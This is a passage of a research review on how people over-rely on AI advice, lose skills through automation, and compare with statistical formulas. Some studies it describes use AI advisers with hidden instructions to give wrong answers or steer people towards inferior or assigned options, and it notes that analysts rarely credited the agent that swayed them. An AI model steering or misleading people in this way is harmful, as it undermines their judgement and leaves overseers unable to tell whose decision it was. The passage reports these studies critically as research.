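Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a limited task but keep thinking about the problem. For example, someone who adds up receipts on a calculator is offloading, because they still decide which expenses to claim, whereas someone who asks a chatbot how much tax they owe and copies the figure onto the form has left the whole judgement to the AI.

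Shaw and Nave's idea of surrender overlaps heavily with automation bias, but they use the term for a general dependence on AI, not just the specific errors that dependence causes. They accept that surrender can be the best policy when the AI is more accurate than the person.

Three experiments with 1,372 people in total used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

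In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot on each puzzle and 121 worked alone. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct, about 25 percentage points more than people working alone, and 31.5% right when it was wrong, about 14 points less.

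The gain was larger than the loss, so access to a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still raised average accuracy, from 46% to about 51%. Assuming people would have used it the same way at any error rate, it would have had to be wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles to lower their accuracy. But people did not seem to notice how unreliable it was. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, and was not significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

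Press reports say that people accepted 73% or 80% of the wrong answers, and both figures come from this paper. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. The rate across all three experiments was lower, at 73.2%, partly because some people in the third were paid for accuracy and followed fewer wrong answers. Both figures leave out the puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, which were nearly half of the total. If those are included, people in the first experiment adopted about 42% of the wrong answers available to them.

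Even 42% overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people often choose without it. If the people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as those working alone, its wrong answers reduced their accuracy from about 46% to about 19%, a loss of 27 percentage points. On the same assumption, roughly two-thirds of those who followed a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway.

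In the second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced people's accuracy on puzzles from 46.9% to 32.6% when they worked without the chatbot. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong. The limit did not make people noticeably more likely to follow a wrong answer once they had consulted the chatbot, although the pooled analysis found a borderline-significant shift towards surrender.

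In the third experiment, some people could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% among those who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But people outside a laboratory rarely find out within seconds that a chatbot was wrong, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money.

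### Answering when "I don't know" would be better

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people admit that they don't know an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer.

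In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask a chatbot. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used wrong answers that the AI had generated in advance. The rate was 44% without AI and 3% with it. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results, and the rate was 35% without AI and 1% with it.

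The extra answers were mostly wrong. In Study 2, people got 28% right on their own and 10% with AI, but their average confidence rating rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Among people paid for accuracy, the average rating rose from 37.7 to 73.5.

The paid group earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so people should have answered only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Those with AI answered about 98% of the questions and got about 17% right, losing roughly 6 cents per question on average.

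Their confidence may explain why they didn't. If a rating of 73.5 means that someone thinks they have a 73.5% chance of being right, answering looked like a good bet. Payment made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.93 of the 6 questions instead of 5.44, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%. But payment gave them no information about which advice was wrong. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payments before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of questions when paid and 2% when unpaid, while paid participants without AI declined 41%.

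To make the AI give wrong answers, the researchers asked about details that people rarely describe online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all the questions wrong. Three more advanced models also failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to bad advice, but not how often AI assistants give it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation. That conclusion is unwarranted, because whether trusting a source is sensible depends on what a person knows about the source at the time. Someone whose assistant has usually been right about films has some reason to expect it to be right again. If the advice had been right, a fall in "I don't know" answers would have been a benefit.

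### Influence where neither option is wrong

An AI can also steer people towards one option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer that option roughly five- to eightfold, but at least three-quarters of the people who used them called them helpful.

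Those people were steered towards a worse choice, but a trial at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether an AI agent could influence experts when neither option was wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to spend about an hour evaluating, with Claude Code's help, an advice service for a fictional farming cooperative. The board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or end it.

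The analysts had to make four choices about method before giving a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how results changed on enrolled and other farms | Compare the farms' results directly, adjusting for known differences |
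| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All member farms |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally | Give more weight to farms that produce more |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. The board had not said whether productivity meant yield per hectare, which measures how well farms use their land, or yield per dollar, which measures how well they use their money. Looking only at enrolled farms shows whether the service helped those who joined, while looking at all farms is closer to estimating what would happen if everyone had it. The two methods of comparison depend on different assumptions that the data can't fully test.

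These choices could decide the result. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press report, each could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board would extend the service only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%.

For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly, without falsifying data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

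The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have chosen that option about half the time by chance. If the agent determined some choices and had no effect on the rest, it determined about 72% of all choices, since half of the remaining 28% would match its option by chance.

This influence does not meet the definition of over-reliance given at the start, because there was no wrong advice to reject. It is still a concern, because the board asked for an expert's judgement and mostly received the result of a coin flip. The coin flip also represents whatever leaning an agent has in ordinary use.

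Many analysts had probably not formed a view before the agent gave its own. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even analysts who had already taken a side changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

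When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They were not necessarily deceiving themselves, since a person convinced by a colleague's argument would naturally give it as their reason and might not think to name the colleague. But a manager reading these justifications could not have told how much of the judgement came from the agent.

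The agent had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. Its randomly assigned preference for extending or ending the service moved the analysts' recommendations by an estimated 17 percentage points (p = 0.069, so this could have been chance). However, its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that the agent affected the recommendation mainly through the analysis, but this comparison was exploratory, so another trial should test it.

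KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registering a plan before collecting data prevents researchers from looking at the results and then choosing whichever analysis looks best. The late registration barely weakens the main finding, because a 72-point effect would show up in almost any reasonable analysis, but it is a stronger reason for caution about the smaller effects.

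The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese press report, says that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But according to 新智元, the comparison group was 11 analysts who had chosen not to use the agent, so the percentages represent about 3 people out of 50 and 6 out of 11. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the two groups may have differed in skill. If the agent did help, a board might reasonably prefer a sound analysis influenced by the agent's leanings to a flawed one done by the analyst alone.

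The trial used one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. The agent also had instructions to argue for one side, which an ordinary agent doesn't have.

### Pathologists and cadets

Other studies report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experiment on time pressure, the 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and later with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

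Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had been to university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

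In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both groups appeared to reject correct advice much more often, cadets in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as rejected whenever someone didn't change their answer. The number of rounds they analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests they included people who already agreed with the AI. If so, the figures can't show which mistake was more common.

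The figures for accepting wrong advice are low for a similar reason. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill. But these figures include people whose first answer was already wrong, so they couldn't be misled. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, about as often as if they had guessed. If both groups did as well in the main task as in practice, then among those who were right at first, the AI misled about 11% of the cadets and about 35% of the public.

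Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain why the cadets did better. As evidence, they point out that cadets changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, while members of the public made little distinction. But the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI assistants had become common, so experience with AI might explain some of the difference.

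### Why the results differ so much

The figures vary partly because researchers count different things. The pathologists' 7% is a share of all their cases, including those in which the AI was right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot's wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points on half the puzzles, which is about 7 fewer correct answers per 100 puzzles overall. So the harm was similar in the two experiments, although one is known for a figure of 80% and the other reports 7%. The similarity is partly luck, because both results depend on how often the AI was wrong.

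The task also matters, especially how easily people can check the answer. The cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide, but people can't check the colour of a uniform in a film they barely remember. Even when people can check an answer, they don't always do it. Anyone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices and get $1.20, yet many people in Shaw and Nave's experiments didn't do this kind of check until they had money and feedback to encourage them.

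Checking an agent's work also requires knowledge and time. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data science test that a large US company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often divided the task into parts and examined the agent's output, which meant they finished less of the test. The participants chose how much to delegate, so the weaker ones may simply have delegated more.

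Expertise seems to have given the analysts in the Anthropic trial less protection. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. A likely reason is that expertise helps people find mistakes, and the agent's recommendations contained none. The pathologists and cadets also gave their own answers before seeing any advice, while the analysts usually saw the agent's advice before they had taken a position.

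The experiments provide little evidence about how people behave when the stakes are high. Small payments made people more careful, but the pathologists took part in an online experiment, so their answers could not harm a patient. Real danger might make people check a machine's advice more, or make them afraid of being blamed for overruling it if it turns out to be right.

Finally, AI was wrong much more often in many of these experiments than it usually is in practice. If Shaw and Nave's chatbot had been right on 95% of the puzzles and people had used it in the same way, their accuracy would have risen by about 23 percentage points. People might check a more reliable chatbot less, but even if they had got every puzzle wrong on which it erred, they would still have gained about 22 points. Following such an assistant without checking is a good policy for puzzles, but not for decisions in which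 a single error could kill someone.

A more accurate agent would not solve the problem in the Anthropic trial, because even an agent that makes no mistakes may favour one defensible option over another. According to KIberblick, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers did not assign it a side. If ten analysts work separately with that agent and reach the same conclusion, their agreement may be little better evidence than one analyst's opinion.

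## What long reliance does to skill

An analyst who lets an AI agent choose the methods for reports may forget how to choose them after several years, though not after a single report. Mansharamani's claim that self-reliance atrophies is about this gradual loss, which hour-long experiments can't show.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about control rooms and cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation could erode an operator's skill. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, usually the routine ones. The operator watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. But physical skills fade without use, and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall. After years of watching, an operator who once ran the plant by hand may do it no better than a beginner.

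The machine also hands over control when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. If the temperature starts swinging after a rusty operator adjusts a valve, they may not know whether the plant is faulty or they made the adjustment badly. They may also know little about the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

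The supervisors of the first automated plants had learned the job by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later supervisors could not be expected to have the same skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

A person who performs badly without an aid may have lost the skill, may never have acquired it, or may be choosing not to use it. The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows why the difference matters. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, so refreshing the skills they already had might not have helped.

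### Learning with AI, then working without it

The strongest evidence is about people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly choose which learners get an aid. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a trial with about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version of the AI that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

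A trial with university students had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most who used AI mainly asked it to explain things. The few who had it write for them submitted better essays at first, but not a week later, when they wrote without AI.

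Existing knowledge may also affect what people learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later wrote better without it, but junior ones did not. In another study, programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library did substantially worse on a test taken without it.

Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, but students at home can use AI to finish early. If students learn 10% more per hour with AI but study for 27% less time, they learn about 20% less overall.

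Students seem to be spending less time on some problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that large datasets on AI use rarely measure learning, but Rismanchian and colleagues had both study times and test results from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which the student has to manipulate on the screen. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students. It barely changed among fifth-graders, who are about ten.

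On supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would take a student from a 60% chance of answering correctly to a 53% chance. The 25% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use is the only explanation they can find for the whole pattern. But cheating with AI could explain the rise in scores on unsupervised tests, and something else, such as weaker reading, could explain the fall on supervised ones. The researchers couldn't see who had used AI, and their data on study time and test results came from different groups of students. Four of the researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS.

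AI can also affect how people use skills they already have. In the second experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied 585 adults who had shown they could solve a simple fraction problem. The participants worked through 11 more problems, either alone or with an AI that would give the answer on request, and then tried three without help. Those who had been given the AI solved 71% of the final three, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone.

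A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions. People who had used the AI may have had less of a warm-up, or they may have got used to instant answers and stopped trying. In the first experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for people who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but not those who got their answers from the AI. The second experiment avoided this flaw. In that experiment, the AI group skipped 10% and the others 7%, a smaller gap that could be due to chance.

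These trials show that AI can reduce how much people learn or how hard they try, depending on how they use it, but not that anyone permanently lost a skill.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Evidence that experienced people lose skills is weaker. The best-known study is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days.

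Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% (226 of 795) of the earlier examinations and 22.4% (145 of 648) of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

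A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking during each examination.

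The results with the AI switched on make the drop harder to interpret. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less often than without it a few months earlier, although after adjustment this difference could have been due to chance. They may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

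Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of about 27 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose skills built up over that long. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI's prompts.

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. After adjustment, both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

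Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any harm may disappear once doctors stop using it altogether. Their trial doesn't settle the matter, because its margin of error allows for a fall to about 23% among experienced doctors. The trial also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing.

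*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, reports that doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline over three years. As in Poland, the doctors were still using AI in half of their examination rooms. But the skill they gained from experience over those years could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

### Pilots and drivers

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows pilots how to steer switched off.

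They had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. The researchers also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but about a third didn't compare a faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones nearby. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning.

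Nobody knows whether these pilots had ever been better at these tasks, because the researchers had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which suggests that following the computer's work may help preserve the skill. But weaker pilots may just be more easily distracted.

A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer is better evidence of a loss, because it tested the same people twice. They learned to fly by instruments, stopped flying for four months and then took another test. They could still handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. However, they had stopped flying altogether, while airline pilots who rely on automation still monitor it.

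The evidence on satellite navigation is weaker still. In 2008, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues found that people who walked a route with GPS drew less accurate maps of it than people who had first been shown the way. The GPS users had learned less about that route, but had not necessarily become worse at finding their way in general. In 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported that drivers who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory. They retested only 13 of the drivers three years later, and found a steeper decline in those who had used GPS more. Some may have used GPS more because their memory was getting worse.

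### When losing a skill costs nothing

Few people can still work out a square root by hand, but this matters little because a calculator is more accurate and nearly always available. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue similarly that if AI reliably spots growths during a colonoscopy, doctors can spend more of their attention on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

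*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study that supports this argument. At 42 US veterans' hospitals and clinics that received the AI, the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. At 97 others without it, the share fell from 51.8% to 51.1%.

Relying on a tool can still improve results overall if it is occasionally unavailable. Suppose an AI raises the share of examinations in which doctors detect adenomas from 28% to 32%, but doctors who get used to it detect them in only 22% when it is off. They gain 4 percentage points when it works and lose 6 when it doesn't, so they do better overall if it is available for more than 60% of examinations. Better average results aren't enough in an aircraft, because one failure can kill everyone on board.

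This calculation also depends on the cases left to the person being ordinary. In Bainbridge's account they are the hardest, so the loss of skill does more damage than an average suggests. An aid can also work normally and still not help with a particular kind of case. In the veterans study, the AI did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, another type of growth that can become cancer. A doctor who has come to rely on the AI's marks may miss these lesions.

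People also need skill to judge the aid itself. Bainbridge called this task impossible when the computer is used because it makes better decisions than the operator, who can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) describe a milder version among 43 software students. Some had used AI to build programs they couldn't understand, so when something went wrong they had to rely on the AI even more. These are the students' own accounts, so they can't show how common the problem is.

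Lost skill can make an aid look better than it is. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, the detection rate was 22.4% in examinations without it and 25.3% in examinations with it. If the AI had caused the doctors' unaided performance to fall, that apparent benefit would have been a partial recovery of what they had lost. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same problem may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in randomised trials.

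### Practising without the aid

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. Some operators may welcome manual control. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching to it.

Recent practice seems to help with manual skills. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots and found that recent practice was a better predictor of how precisely they flew by hand than total experience. Simulators can also preserve skills for rare emergencies. In 2011, Sylvain Boet and colleagues reported that anaesthetists who practised opening a blocked airway in a single simulator session still performed better up to a year later than before it.

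But practice has to resemble the problems people will face. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had already pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

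When doctors practise on real patients without the AI, they may miss growths it would have found. Suppose, in the colonoscopy example, that the AI is unavailable for 2% of examinations and that regular practice keeps unaided detection at 28% instead of 22%. If doctors switch the AI off for more than a further 3% of examinations, they will miss more adenomas during practice than their better skills help them find when the AI is unavailable. They could practise on recorded examinations instead. Practice on patients would be more useful if it also helped doctors find growths that the AI misses.

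Hospitals also need to know whether their doctors' skills are declining. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend recording performance with and without AI separately. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose testing people regularly without AI and measuring decline as the change in a person's score divided by the time between tests, but they tried this only in a computer simulation. Measuring decline through routine examinations would be slow, because a hospital would need about 800 examinations without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. Testing each doctor on a set of recorded examinations with known adenomas would give a clearer result much sooner.

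## When formulas beat judgement and overrides do harm

Keeping a skill is most useful where people's judgement is at least as good as the aid. On many prediction tasks their judgement is worse, even when the aid is a formula simple enough to work out on paper. This is a problem for Mansharamani, because clients who keep control of a decision can overrule advice that is better than their own judgement.

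### Meehl's comparison

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, someone thinks the facts over and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule, such as an equation or a points score, combines them. The "clinicians" in this research include parole boards and admissions committees as well as doctors.

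Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison of formulas with expert judgement back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess made predictions by counting how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but they were much worse at predicting who would fail and left many cases undecided.

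In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high-school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

Meehl found about 20 such studies. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, after a critic corrected one that Meehl had scored in the clinicians' favour.

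Grove and Meehl later collected 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The statistical method was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. A difference counted as clear if it was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Clinicians' training and experience made little difference. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used, and more. The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

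This is a modest advantage, and people matched the formula in nearly half of the studies. But a formula is usually much cheaper than an expert, so there is still reason to use it when the two perform equally well.

Some of the exceptions are in medicine. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study in which an intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients made better predictions than a standard scoring system. The doctor may have noticed signs that the score left out. A later version of the system predicted survival better than doctors did.

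### Adding up the right facts

Statisticians usually choose a formula's weights to fit past cases as closely as possible. The psychologist Robyn Dawes called a formula "improper" if its weights were chosen any other way, such as by making them all equal. In his 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, he compared such formulas with human judges. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with what happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

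| What they predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

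Equal weights did better than fitted weights in three of the four rows because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to calculate them. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 past cases per factor to do better than equal weights.

Getting the weights wrong also makes little difference. Suppose two unrelated factors are on the same scale. A score that counts the first one twice correlates 0.80 with a score that counts the second one twice, so the two formulas will put people in a similar order. The person building the formula must still choose factors that matter and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

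The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges were an admissions committee, and Dawes could compare its ratings with later results for only 23 students. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval around 0.19 runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the formula's 0.48. The committee had also already turned away the applicants it rated lowest, and a rating tends to correlate less with later results among people who all scored well on it. The two rows on grades don't have this second problem, because the judges had not selected the students.

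Equal weights are mainly a good choice when data are scarce. Across their 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that fitted weights worked best and that adding up raw scores worked less well. Dawes put the factors on a common scale before adding them, because otherwise an exam marked out of 800 would far outweigh a grade average marked out of 4.

### Why people lose to a formula

A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while people's answers vary with their mood, their tiredness and the case they saw last. Suppose a judge's ratings would correlate 0.5 with the outcome if the judge always weighed the facts in their usual way. If half of the variance in the actual ratings is random, the correlation falls to 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35.

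Researchers can remove this randomness by working out the weights a judge normally uses and applying them consistently. When they did this for the judges in Illinois, the average correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.50. Formulas with random weights of the correct sign reached 0.51. The judges' own weights were therefore no better than random ones, and the improvement came from consistency.

A formula fitted to past cases also takes account of base rates, meaning how common each outcome is. Dawes and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania study in which about 25% of parolees failed within a year. Suppose an interviewer gets a bad feeling about a prisoner, and such feelings are twice as common with prisoners who go on to fail as with those who succeed. The odds of failure rise from 1:3 to 2:3, a probability of 40%, so the prisoner will still probably succeed. An interviewer who forgets the base rate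 and predicts failure for every such prisoner will be wrong about 60% of them. In the study itself, the interviewers' ratings barely correlated with what happened (0.06 at most). A formula based on the type of offence, past convictions and breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is also poor.

Finally, only the factors included in a formula can affect its result. In 2018, Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan reported that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences after a local college football team unexpectedly lost.

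Experts are still necessary. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists rated nine features of tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then gave each sample an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings predicted survival. The pathologists could judge the features that mattered but couldn't combine them well, which Dawes thinks is typical of experts.

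### Broken legs, real and imagined

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. He gave the earlier example of the man who breaks his leg before a predicted trip to the cinema. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data. Anyone can confirm that the leg is broken, and the injury almost certainly keeps him at home.

Most facts that tempt people to overrule a formula are less decisive than they seem. A manager may reject an applicant for seeming nervous in the interview, despite a good test score. But the manager may have misread the applicant, and nervousness may have little to do with the job. If nerves also lowered the test score, the formula has already counted them.

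People also forget that applicants with better scores may have special strengths too. At the University of Oregon, Dawes wanted to reject applicants below a certain score automatically. He told the admissions committee that he was doing so, but secretly forwarded any low scorers who seemed to have an unusual strength. His colleagues did not notice, and rated none of these applicants highly enough to have any chance of admission. For each of them, another applicant had a comparable strength and a better score.

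Experience may not correct the mistake, because people can make their own predictions come true, like the physician who spread typhoid while checking for it. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, serves it less attentively and gets a small tip.

### How often an override has to be right

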